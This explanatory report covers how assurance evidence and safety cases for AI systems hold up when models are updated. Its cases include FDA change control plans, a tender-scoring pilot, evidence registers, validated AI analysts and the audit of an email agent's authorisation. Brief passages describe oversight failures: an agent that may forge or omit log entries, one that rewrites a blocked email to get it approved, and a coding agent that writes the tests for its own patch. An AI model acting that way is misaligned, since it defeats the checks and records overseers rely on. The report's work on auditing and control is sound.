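The FDA doesn't forbid companies from reusing a test set, but it asks how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. One option is for a separate team to hold the data and tell the developers only whether the model passed. Another is to add new patients regularly, which also keeps the set up to date as scanners and patients change. Adding patients can be expensive, because if 1% of the people screened have the disease, finding 400 new cases means screening about 40,000 people.

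### An update made under a plan

A published example of a real update comes from Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. Doctors sometimes need a surgical biopsy to distinguish this disease from similar ones. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compare the FDA-authorised version with version 2 in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Several of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

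Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 combines version 1's model with a new one that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of that information is missing, the software uses version 1. This is safer than guessing the missing values, and it means the evidence for version 1 still matters.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same overall criteria as version 1, which were sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly rules out. Neither measure could fall ten or more percentage points below version 1's.

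| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, of 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Correctly ruled out, of 217 without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

Version 2 met every criterion. The lower Wilson limits were 34.4% for sensitivity and 83.0% for specificity, both above the thresholds.

The evidence that version 2 is better is weak, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. The two versions gave different answers for only 10 of the 300 patients. From the totals, version 2 must have been right about eight of these and version 1 about the other two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in nine. Both versions also detected only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good, so the extra information did not improve detection in people with the mildest disease.

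A margin of ten percentage points is generous when the old version detects only 41% of cases. A new version could miss almost a quarter of the patients the old one detected and still fall within the margin. Version 2 was far from this limit. The margin would matter more for a later version that lost some sensitivity in exchange for another benefit.

Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, so neither could benefit from easier cases, which makes the comparison more precise. None of those patients were in the training data. But the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them when it evaluated version 2, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list the reuse as a limitation. The study is good evidence that version 2 is about as accurate as version 1 on these patients, but weaker evidence that this holds for new ones. Reusing the same 300 patients to test versions 3 and 4 would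 weaken the evidence further each time.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

A change falls within a plan only if the plan lists it and the company follows the protocol. The device must also keep its intended use and, in general, its indications (the condition and patients it is for). FDA uses hypothetical devices to show which changes fall within a plan and which do not.

| Device | Within its plan | Needs a new submission |
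|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Give fewer false alarms | Claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Run on phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use heat-sensing cameras, or offer the software directly to patients |
| Feeding tube checker | Detect more misplaced tubes | Also detect collapsed lungs |
| Ventilator adviser | Retrain for patients with a particular condition | Do the same retraining but judge it against a different reference standard |

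In the monitor example, the company retrains the model as planned and discovers that it can now predict trouble. This would be useful to doctors, but the plan has no test for predictions, so the company can't advertise the new ability until the FDA has reviewed it.

In the ventilator example, the change is on the list and only the method of judging it differs. FDA still expects a new submission, because otherwise a company that disliked a result could choose another definition of the right answer. Deviating from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA could have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

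The FDA will consider plans for software that retrains itself while in use. It suggests setting boundaries on what automatic updates can change, but it warns that such devices are more complex and encourages companies to discuss them with the agency first. If a model updated every night, the company would also have to automate the acceptance test and keep finding new patients whose correct diagnosis was already known.

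### Who checks the records

The manufacturer runs the tests, decides whether the new version passed, and files the results in its own quality system. The FDA expects the manufacturer to produce the same information it would otherwise have submitted, and to keep that information for the expected life of the device and at least two years after release.

The FDA doesn't routinely see these results before the update reaches patients. If the company later makes a submission for another reason, it includes a summary of the changes made under the plan, but the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. An inspector who visits the company can examine the full records. Until then, it's possible that nobody outside the company has read the test report for the version a hospital is using.

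The FDA can refuse to clear a plan if the company's quality system is so poor that it could put patients at serious risk. For the highest-risk devices, it must refuse approval if the quality system breaks the rules. Another company that wants to use an updated device as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA last cleared, before any changes under the plan, so that an update the FDA has never reviewed doesn't become the standard for another device.

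Hospital reports are a further check, but a weaker one for diagnostic software than for pumps. A tenfold overdose may make a patient collapse within minutes, whereas a patient whose disease the software missed may not find out for years and may never connect the delay with an update. FDA sensibly asks companies how they will track wrong diagnoses that don't meet the definition of an adverse event, but it leaves the method to them.

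An auditor checking an update should therefore start with dates and versions. The records need to show that FDA authorised the plan before the company ran the test, that the tested model is the one now in use, and how many earlier versions the company tried on the same patients. The number of earlier versions is the easiest to leave out, because a company can report fully and accurately on the version that passed without mentioning that, say, 19 others failed.

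### How a plan differs from an assurance case

A change control plan has an advantage over most assurance cases because the company chooses the test before it knows the result. This limits confirmation bias, since the company can't quietly lower the pass mark or switch to a more favorable measurement if the new model does poorly.

But a plan doesn't have to contain a full argument that a device that passes the test is safe. Suppose the retrained intensive care monitor detects as many unstable patients as before and gives fewer false alarms, but sounds the alarm two minutes later. If the test checks only whether the alarm sounded, the new version passes. An assurance case would have to connect "the alarm sounds" to "a nurse arrives in time", so a reviewer would be more likely to notice that nobody had measured the delay.

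FDA does ask for some of this reasoning. Companies should consider how their measurements show that the modified device is safe to use and what clinical considerations led to the acceptance criteria. They also have to explain in the impact assessment how the tests deal with the risks. A careful company could turn its answers into a good argument, but FDA doesn't ask it to set out the claims and assumptions in a form that a reviewer can challenge one by one. For instance, Fibresolve's sensitivity threshold of 30% may be reasonable for software that helps some patients avoid a biopsy, but a reviewer can't tell from the number alone why 30% is enough and 25% isn't.

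An assurance case and a change control plan would work well together. The case could include the claim "Every version released under the plan detects at least 90% of patients with the disease", with the plan and the latest test report as evidence. After each update, the company would replace the report and check that the rest of the argument still held. The plan would set the pass mark in advance, which would keep the company from lowering it after a disappointing result. In the argument, the company would also explain what the test didn't cover.

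### The European Union's rule on changes determined in advance

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. After a "substantial modification", a provider must normally repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

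The Act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. This exclusion seems to cover a company that retrains its model and releases a new version every few months, as well as a device that learns by itself.

The EU rule is much less detailed than the FDA's guidance. The documentation must describe the changes and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, but the Act doesn't require a four-part protocol or a comparison with both the original and the previous version. A company with a plan already written for the FDA could probably reuse most of it. The company might still need approval for the same change under the EU's separate law on medical devices, because the exception applies only to the AI Act.

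These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, a category that included medical devices in the original Act.

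## Replacing the language model inside a system

A manufacturer with a change control plan retrains its own model, so it knows when a new version exists and can test it before release. Many organisations instead build a system around a language model that another company runs. They write the prompts and the surrounding software, but the supplier decides when the model changes.

### A government tender-evaluation system

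Lee, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describe a pilot of this kind in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). Two people usually score each bid for a government contract independently, then settle their differences by discussion or with the help of a third person. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaces one of the two. It receives the bid, the policy documents and the scoring rubric in its prompt, and produces scores with reasons. The developers chose not to train it on past decisions, because it might then have agreed with the human reviewers just by copying them.

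Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the safety case compares the new process with the old one. Its top claim is that a person working with the model is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. To test this, human pairs and human-model pairs scored 200 synthetic tenders. The human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the human-model pairs 2.8%, both below the 5% limit set in advance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is safe to adopt, with continued monitoring.

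The evidence is weaker than this suggests. If each tender counts as one trial, the upper 95% Wilson limit for 2.8% of 200 is about 6.1%, which is above the threshold. The true interval may be narrower, because the researchers presumably averaged several scores per tender (2.8% of 200 isn't a whole number). They also introduce the 5% as a limit on how much worse the new process may be, but then apply it to the new process's own rate. A mixed pair that was inconsistent 4.9% of the time would pass, even though it was inconsistent over 60% more often than two people.

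A person and a model could also agree and both be wrong, for example because both are too easily impressed by a well-written bid. They scored the tenders independently in the trial, but in use the model's assessments are supposed to assist the remaining reviewer. The reviewer may start to defer to them, which would reduce inconsistency while making the process worse.

### When the supplier changes the model

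Lee and colleagues give supplier-controlled updates as one reason traditional safety cases fit AI badly. The owner can't freeze the configuration it tested, and the risks may change in ways the owner can't anticipate or verify.

The case study doesn't include a model change, but its evidence shows what a change would affect. The 3.0% baseline compares people with people, so it would still apply, as would the 200 tenders and the scoring rubric. The 2.8% result would still be true of the old model but would no longer support the top claim. Repeating that measurement for the new model might be quick, because the owner could compare its scores with those the human reviewers have already given. Checking the new model's written reasons would take longer, because experts would have to read them.

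Replacing the language model can greatly change a system's error rate. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with a hypothesis-testing agent that was meant to report a non-existent effect no more than 10% of the time. On one benchmark, the estimated rate was 8.2% with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78% with Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from the same company.

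The owner may not know that the model has changed. Lee and colleagues identify their model only as GPT-4o, and a supplier can serve several versions under one name. If the supplier won't fix the version, the owner could send the same 20 old tenders to the model every night and check whether the scores change. The owner would first have to measure how much the scores vary when the model stays the same, and this test would still miss a change that affected only other kinds of tender.

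### The continuous-evolution pattern

For systems that keep changing, Lee and colleagues propose a reusable argument with the top claim "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U." They didn't apply it to the tender system, but the right-hand column below gives a possible application.

| Part of the argument | What the owner has to show | In the tender system |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned scope | Which versions and limits the claim covers | A dated model, a numbered prompt and rubric, and the kinds of contract tested |
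| Comparison | No statistically significant degradation from the previous version or another system | Inconsistency with the old and new models |
| Monitored thresholds | Safety performance indicators stay within limits declared in advance | Disagreement on live tenders stays below 5% |
| Change control and rollback | A formal procedure governs updates and can reverse them | The old model stays available until reviewers accept the new one |

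The owner also keeps dated evidence, traceable to earlier versions, and an audit trail showing who approved the revised case.

The comparison needs a stricter test. Suppose the owner tries the two models on separate sets of 200 tenders, and the reviewers disagree on 6 with the old model and 14 with the new one. The disagreement rate has more than doubled, but an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level finds no significant difference. A small test therefore makes a bad update easier to approve. A non-inferiority margin, like the intensive care monitor's, would be safer. Lee and colleagues require one in the pattern they used for the tender system. The owner should also compare each version with the original, as in FDA's plans.

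Rollback also depends on the supplier. An owner can reinstall an earlier version of software it runs itself, but not a hosted model that the supplier has withdrawn. The owner may then have to use two human reviewers instead, which is practical only if it still employs enough of them.

### Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI

The idea of a safety case that changes with the model predates this pattern. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposed it for the most capable general-purpose models. According to Lee and colleagues, the proposal uses safety performance indicators and "Checkable Safety Arguments", which link claims to the state of the system so that software can check them. A Dynamic Safety Case Management System then helps people revise the case and automates some of the work.

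For instance, a developer might claim that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, citing tests of one version. If the claim is linked to that version number, software can flag the claim as soon as the developer deploys another version. People still have to decide whether the old tests apply to the new one. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their proposal on a template for this kind of argument about cyber capabilities.

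It was an early statement of what such a system should do, and much of what the system would need was still missing in 2026. Lee and colleagues thought dynamic safety cases for frontier AI would need automation, tooling standards and agreement on which sources of live data to trust. They also reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured arguments, and found that at most 10% linked claims to monitoring and governance after deployment.

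Researchers have since worked on separate parts of the problem. Some of this work has been tested in experiments, but some is only a specification with a demonstration script.

### Which evidence does a new model invalidate?

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules for what to do after software detects a change. R-BED is a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system. Each entry in its Evidence Validity Register records the claim, the exact configuration tested, the date, an owner and when the evidence needs review. The entry also lists the components the evidence depends on and grades each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral.

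Each change to a component is graded as a patch, minor or major. Evidence becomes invalid if it depends critically on a component that undergoes a major change. For each step down in the grade of the change or in how strongly the evidence depends on the component, the response weakens by one step, from invalidating the evidence to retesting, then review, then no action.

Srivastava applies the rules to an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds. A server outside the model blocks refunds above a limit, and another control restricts the agent to the current customer's account. The table shows what happens to four evidence records when the language model changes.

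| Evidence | Assumed dependence on the model | Minor update | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced attempts to issue refunds above the limit | Critical | Retest | Invalid |
| Forced attempts to read another customer's account | Relevant | Review | Retest |
| Monitoring drill | Peripheral | No action | Review |
| Drill measuring how fast staff detect a problem | None | No action | No action |

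After the major change, the claim about refund limits goes back to "Unresolved", and whoever authorised the agent has to review the authorisation. The owner saves some work because the last record needs no action and a person only has to confirm that the monitoring drill still applies.

The assumed dependencies, which are only illustrative, determine every result in the table. Srivastava reconstructed them to reproduce a table already in the R-BED specification. The example can show that the rules give definite answers but not that those answers are right.

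Two engineers could easily classify the model differently in the first record. In its test, none of 60 forced attempts to issue an excessive refund succeeded. One engineer might call the model critical to this result, because a new model could send requests in a form that nobody had tried. Another might call it peripheral, because the server is supposed to block excessive refunds whatever the model requests. If the model were classified as peripheral, even a major model change would lead only to a review.

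There are several ways to establish the dependencies, but none is fully satisfactory. The owner could use software to record every component running during each test, in a log much like the manifests proposed at York. But the model was probably running in most of the tests, so nearly everything would count as dependent on it. Engineers could judge the dependencies themselves, but those Borg and colleagues interviewed often doubted their answers about software that was far easier to trace.

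The owner could get better evidence by swapping the model, rerunning every test and seeing which results changed. A changed result would expose a dependency that somebody had missed or graded too low, but an unchanged one would be less informative, because the next model might still affect it. The register is supposed to save the owner the work of rerunning everything, but a full rerun still seems worth doing for the first few model changes, and occasionally after that as an audit.

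The size of the change is just as hard to grade. The supplier's version number is a poor guide, since the two Claude models both have the number 3.5. Many small patches could also add up to a large change without triggering a retest. Srivastava acknowledges this and leaves the owner to set a cumulative limit.

One rule sensibly requires a retest after any change larger than a patch if the evidence has no declared dependencies. But the rule doesn't cover evidence whose list of dependencies is incomplete. If someone lists the server and forgets the model, the register will treat a new model as irrelevant to that evidence.

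Srivastava has released a script that reproduces the example, but the public R-BED software doesn't yet include the register. Nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions, and it is unknown how much work the records take to maintain.

### Model changes that need no new evidence

Some claims can survive a change of model because they don't depend on the model's choices. Sun and colleagues prove a result of this kind for "AI analysts", agents that analyse data and reach a decision. One of their example analysts decides whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. They want to limit false positives, such as declaring two products equivalent when they aren't.

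Suppose the language model can choose only from a fixed list of *k* analyses, and ordinary code carries out whichever one it chooses. For data *x*, let *d*ᵢ(*x*) be 1 if analysis *i* gives a positive result and 0 if it doesn't. If the model chooses analysis *j*, then

*d*ⱼ(*x*) ≤ max(*d*₁(*x*), …, *d*ₖ(*x*)).

The right-hand side is the "any-path rule", which gives a positive result whenever any allowed analysis would. The model can't produce a false positive on data where this rule doesn't. If the owner has shown that the rule's false positive rate is at most 4.5%, the same limit holds for every model, even one that always picks the worst analysis. The owner can therefore replace the model or rewrite the prompt without running new simulations, and an unannounced update by the supplier can't invalidate the guarantee.

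The guarantee has several conditions:

- Every run has to follow one of the allowed paths, and fixed code has to compute the decision from the data. The model can't write an analysis of its own.
- The owner has to validate the any-path rule on simulated studies where the right answer is negative. The upper confidence limit on the false positive rate must be low enough in every scenario.
- The real study's data must follow one of the validated scenarios.
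- Each study gets one binding run, and the analyst can't change how it decides by remembering earlier studies.

The third condition is the hardest to check. In the drug example, Sun and colleagues tried the deployed versions on 690 scenarios outside the validated set. In at least 666 of them, the estimated false positive rate stayed at or below 5%. It reached as high as 5.8% in the exceptions, which all involved people dropping out of a study for reasons connected with their results.

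The guarantee also makes the analyst more cautious. In one of the paper's examples, two tests each have a false positive rate near 5%, but accepting a positive result from either raises the rate to 5.87%. With ten unrelated tests at 5% each, the rate would be about 40%. The developer has to keep the list of tests short or make each test stricter, and stricter tests miss more real effects.

If the model can write its own analyses, there is no fixed list of analyses to validate, so the owner has to pin the model to one version and test the whole analyst before each update. Sun and colleagues propose a procedure for this called continual validation. It tests each update on newly simulated data and allows each successive update a smaller chance of passing by luck. The tenth update is allowed a hundredth of the first one's chance. With their settings, the chance of ever deploying a version with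 a false positive rate above 4.52% in a validated scenario is at most 0.5%, however many updates the developer tries. This limit holds even if a company retrains its diagnostic model 20 times and releases the one version that passes.

They tested continual validation in simulation on the drug analyst and on another analyst that decides whether to launch features in a shopping app. An AI developer proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. The drug analyst's highest false positive rate was 9.8% without validation and 4.5% with it, and the shopping analyst's was 18.3% without and 4.4% with. With validation, the final analysts had 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that they would have had with the best valid updates. The updates changed settings and decision rules but not the analyst's language model, so the simulations did not test the guarantee about model swaps, which rests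 on the proof.

The proof covers only false positives. The guarantee would still hold if a new model always chose the least sensitive analysis or referred every study to a person, although either would make the analyst useless.

The refund agent's server limit works on a similar principle. If the server blocks every excessive refund, the claim about the limit doesn't need new evidence when the model changes, but a claim that the agent pays refunds to the right customers does. The tender system has no equivalent safeguard, because the result people use is the model's own judgement. A fixed rule could send every large disagreement between the person and the model to a third reviewer, but it wouldn't catch a bid that both had misjudged, so the tender system's owner still has to test each new model.

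### Could automated review keep pace?

Even with new test results, somebody still has to decide whether the argument holds, which can take a lot of reading. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) argues that AI tools now produce code, tests and summaries faster than ordinary review can handle.

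Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of the reviewing. They collected human-written GSN assurance cases for healthcare, automotive and computing systems, and converted the diagrams into structured text. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed the cases using the four steps of Kelly's method, from understanding the argument to trying to defeat it.

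The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. The first explained GSN and the review step. The second added instructions to identify each problem, describe it and suggest a correction. The third also included an example review written by a person. Using every combination would produce 48 reviews of each assurance case. The models scored the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The researchers then assessed the models' reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness.

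DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the assurance cases best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models did fairly well, but they sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to test them on the same task to find out.

The reviewers in the study read the argument but not the test files behind it. A silent model update leaves the argument's wording unchanged, so even a much better reviewer could miss it. A simple program that compares the tested version with the running one would be more useful, provided the supplier reports versions honestly.

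The three measures of quality also do not count the serious faults a reviewer misses. A reviewer can write a coherent, useful and informative review and still overlook a claim that the new model has made false. To measure this, researchers could plant outdated evidence in several assurance cases and count how often each reviewer finds it.

An automated reviewer is a language model that its supplier may update, so evidence that it reviews well can go out of date too. It may also share blind spots with the system under review, especially if both use the same model. Dykstra thinks the risk is greatest when the workflow that benefits from a conclusion also produces or selects the evidence for it, such as when a coding agent writes a patch and then the tests used to check it.

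Automated review could probably keep pace with frequent updates if it were limited to finding broken links, listing the claims that mention the model and suggesting objections. Software can rerun the tests just as fast. A person would still have to decide whether to accept a new model for serious uses. Waiting for that decision does little harm if the owner can keep using the old version, because reviewers then have to keep up only with the updates the owner chooses to adopt. They face a deadline when the supplier announces that it will withdraw the old version.

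## Documenting one agent authorisation: the external-email example

This example concerns whether an agent had permission to send a particular external email. An authorisation decision permits a particular agent to take a particular action under a stated policy. A new language model can undermine evidence about what a system will do next, but it can't change what the system has already done. An argument about a single past action therefore avoids many of the problems that retraining causes, and it is short enough to write out in full.

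In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) works through the example of a firm whose agent can read one folder of documents, summarise them and email them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao invented the records for teaching and didn't run an agent, so the example can show what follows from a given set of records but not how often real firms keep such records.

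### Four emails

Nobody could check the firm's statement, because it doesn't specify a policy, a period or the records needed to verify it. Zhao rewrites it as a narrower claim: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

Under P-7, each such email must fall within a *grant*, which is a permission, issued by an authorisation server, that states what an agent may do. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. A person may approve several documents for one recipient at once.

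The new claim is easier to check partly because it covers less. P-7 doesn't apply to emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a whole document into the body of a message without breaking the rule.

The agent logs its own actions, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. Every external email has to pass through the gateway, which computes the hash of each attachment itself. The gateway's log is an independent record, meaning that neither the audited agent nor its operators control the component that writes it.

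| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Cites grant g-5531 | A person approved that grant | Recipient and attachment match the grant | Complies |
| tx-23 | Confirmation click, no grant | Complete, with no grant that covers the email | Delivered to an outside press address | Violates P-7 |
| tx-31 | No grant | Lost for that hour | Can't show whether anyone approved | Undecidable |
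| Fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from a shared account | Undecidable |

The three logs are consistent for tx-19. The user alvarez approved the grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 to the recipient named in the grant, with the right attachment.

Two days later the agent sent tx-23. The agent's log shows that someone using alvarez's account confirmed the email in the agent's chat window, but the server has no record of a grant for it. The missing record shows a violation only if the server's log is complete for the period in which somebody could have approved a grant. Because P-7 allows people to approve batches in advance, that period may begin well before the email. A gap in the log on 5 March, for example, could hide a grant that covers tx-23.

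The firm lost the server's log for the hour of tx-31 when it moved its storage. Somebody may or may not have approved a grant during that hour. An auditor who reported a violation would be treating a missing record as a missing approval. The agent's entry also lacks a correlation identifier, the reference that links entries about the same action in different logs. Zhao wants auditors to report the lost log as a fault in record-keeping, separately from the verdict on the email.

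The idea of an "undecidable" verdict comes from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant record contains, an auditor can't decide whether an agent complied, however many other events the system logs.

The fourth email is in the gateway's log but not the agent's. The agent may have sent it without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If a person sent the email, the March claim doesn't cover it. If the agent sent it, the email is a violation, provided the grant log is complete for the relevant period. The firm could avoid this uncertainty in future by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

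The claim about March is false because of tx-23 alone, since a single violation refutes a claim about every email. Without tx-23, the other two would make the claim undecidable.

The firm might reply that a person did approve tx-23 by clicking a button, which may be true in the loose sense of its original statement. Zhao wants the policy and the rule for reaching a verdict fixed before anyone looks at the records, so that the firm can't choose whichever meaning of "approve" suits the evidence.

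### Why a confirmation click is not a grant

P-7 builds on *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a framework for establishing which agent is acting and what it may do. AIMS is based mainly on OAuth, an existing standard that lets one program act on a user's behalf in another program.

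To get a user's permission under OAuth, the agent sends the user to the authorisation server, where the user signs in and approves the request. The server then gives the agent a code. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token, which represents what the server has authorised the agent to do and for whom. The service that receives the token can check it before acting.

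When a user confirms an action by clicking a button in the agent's chat window, the agent's own software displays the button and records the click. The authorisation server issues nothing, so the mail gateway has nothing to check. A faulty or hijacked agent could write the same log entry without a click. Kasselman and colleagues therefore write that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the server. For instance, the server could send a notification to the user's phone and issue the grant only after the user approves the request there. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that their suggested protocol for this doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task.

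A grant can also be too broad to be useful. A token that lets the agent "send email" would cover tx-23 as well as tx-19. P-7 avoids this by requiring the exact recipient and attachment. The minimum audit record in AIMS covers the agent, the user, the tool, the action requested, the decision and the time, among other things, but not the attachment or, as Zhao points out, the recipient. A firm could therefore log everything on the list and still be unable to tell whether an email complied with P-7.

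The rule about confirmations was in the 6 July 2026 version of the document by Kasselman and colleagues. The IETF's working group on workload identity has since adopted the work, and by 9 September the IETF listed the document as replaced by a working-group draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Zhao quotes the same rule from the first version of the replacement. The replacement is still a draft, so the working group may change it, and it creates no legal duty.

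People in the group are also working on the missing details. A September thread on its mailing list (IETF, 2026) is about binding OAuth-authorised calls to the specific arguments of a tool call. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* page lists a separate proposal for signed records of an agent's authorisation as a related draft, but the group had not adopted it.

### A GSN argument for tx-19

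Zhao doesn't use GSN. The argument below is this report's reconstruction from the records in the example, so its structure and wording are not Zhao's. One strategy, "argument over who acted, under which rule, with what approval and to what effect", connects the top claim to the four claims below it.

| Element | Content | Record and writer |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The agent was authorised to send tx-19 when it did | Supported by G2 to G5 |
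| G2: identity | The document agent sent tx-19 on behalf of alvarez | Token for grant g-5531 (authorisation server) and log entry (agent) |
| G3: policy | Version 3 of P-7 was in force on 4 March | None in the example, so G3 is undeveloped |
| G4: approval | Before the agent sent tx-19, alvarez approved a grant naming this recipient and attachment | Grant log, 10:02:11 (authorisation server) |
| G5: effect | The delivered email had that recipient and attachment | Delivery log, 10:02:15 (mail gateway) |
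| A1 | The clocks of the server and the gateway agree to within four seconds | Assumed |
| A2 | Only alvarez uses alvarez's account | Assumed |

Writing the argument out shows that it lacks a record of which policy was in force when the email was sent. The three logs can show that tx-19 met version 3 of P-7, which is all that the claim about March requires. But if the firm had replaced version 3 with a stricter version on 1 March, the email might have met the old policy and still been unauthorised. A dated register of policies would provide the missing record.

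Assumption A1 is easy to overlook. P-7 requires approval before the email is sent, but different machines record the approval and sending times. If the gateway's clock were more than four seconds ahead of the server's, the agent could have sent the email before alvarez approved it. Most firms keep their clocks closer together than that, but an auditor would want to know how this firm does it.

The claim about identity has the weakest support. The fourth email shows that a person may be able to use the agent's account, so the gateway's log can't establish that the agent sent tx-19. The token shows that the agent had permission, but only the agent's own log shows that the agent used that permission. Zhao assumes that an agent's log may omit actions but never contains actions the agent didn't take. Without that assumption, one of the agent's operators could have sent the file by hand and added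 the entry afterwards.

The log also records the agent's version as 2.4.1. The version doesn't affect the verdict under P-7, but it would matter to somebody investigating which model chose the attachment. It may not identify the model, because someone could have replaced the language model without changing the agent's version number. Zhao recommends recording identifiers for the model, the tool definitions and the controls in each run.

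Even with every gap filled, G1 would establish only that the agent had permission. Alvarez may have approved the wrong document by mistake, or without opening it. P-7 also doesn't cover the text of the message sent with the attachment. The argument also omits earlier events. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's first email, and the agent then changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If that had happened with tx-19, the email would still comply with P-7, but an investigator would probably want to know about the first attempt.

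### Is a structured record enough?

For an ordinary email like tx-19, GSN adds little to a well-designed record. A program can check whether the grant precedes the delivery and whether the recipient and hash match. A field for the policy version would fill the gap in G3 without a diagram, as long as whoever completes it relies on the firm's register.

The useful parts of the GSN argument are the reasons these fields are enough and the assumptions behind those reasons. Both are the same for every email under version 3, so the firm could write the argument once, as a GSN pattern, and keep a row of data for each email. Otherwise, an agent that sends 200 emails a day would generate 200 nearly identical diagrams a day, the kind of bulky, unread paperwork that Haddon-Cave criticised in military safety cases.

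A separate diagram might be worthwhile when somebody disputes a decision. If alvarez denied approving tx-19, the diagram would show the challenge against assumption A2, and a reader could see that the gateway evidence was unaffected. The firm could then look for sign-in records or signs that someone had stolen the password.

The argument for tx-19 also stays valid if the firm later adopts version 4 of the policy or retrains the agent, because it concerns an email sent under the old version. The pattern needs reviewing before anyone uses it for new emails.

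### One email, every email, and prevention

A firm that can document tx-19 might claim to have shown much more, so the table separates three claims that a customer could easily confuse.

| Claim | Records needed | What the firm has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was authorised to send tx-19 | The policy in force, the grant and the delivery | These records concern the same email, and their writers are reliable |
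| It was authorised to send every email in March | A complete delivery log, a record of who sent each email, and a grant for each one the agent sent | No email could leave the firm without passing the gateway |
| The system prevents unauthorised emails | The configuration, the design of the control, and tests that try to defeat it | The tests cover the ways an email could get out, and later changes won't weaken the control |

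An auditor can show that an email was authorised by finding the right grant, even if the grant log is incomplete. To show that an email was *not* authorised, as with tx-23, the auditor needs to know that no grant is missing from the log.

For the second claim, the auditor has to match every delivery to a grant. This requires the gateway's records, because a search that starts from the agent's log would never find the fourth email. The firm also has to rule out other routes out of its systems. If somebody gave the agent a web browser, it might be able to send a document through a webmail site, and the gateway would have no record of it.

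The third claim is about what the system would do in circumstances that may not have arisen yet, so it needs an ordinary assurance case. In this example the claim was false on 6 March, when the gateway delivered tx-23 without a grant. But a month in which every email had a grant wouldn't prove it true. If the agent had sent 300 emails in March, all with grants, the calculation used earlier for the Nimrod's accident-free hours would give 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of its emails lack one. The calculation also assumes that later emails are like those in March, but a retrained model may behave differently.

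Zhao suggests having the gateway check the grant before it delivers an email. The firm could then test the gateway by sending it emails with no grant, an expired grant, the wrong recipient or an altered attachment. As with the evidence for the refund agent's spending limit, these test results could still apply after the firm changes the language model.

The agent's configuration is useful evidence for the third claim but nearly useless for the second. In the example, it shows that the firm has set up an approval step and that the agent's tools let it email anyone, which is a good reason to want a check at the gateway. It doesn't show what the agent sent in March or whether the approval step worked.

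### Why an agent's own log can't prove it is complete

The agent's log in the example is signed and forms a "hash chain", in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. The log passes every check but is missing an email that the gateway recorded. Zhao proves that this weakness isn't specific to the example.

The proof compares two possible histories of the same month:

- In history 1, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and logs both.
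- In history 2, the agent sends *a*, *b* and a third email, *c*, which has no grant. It logs only *a* and *b*.

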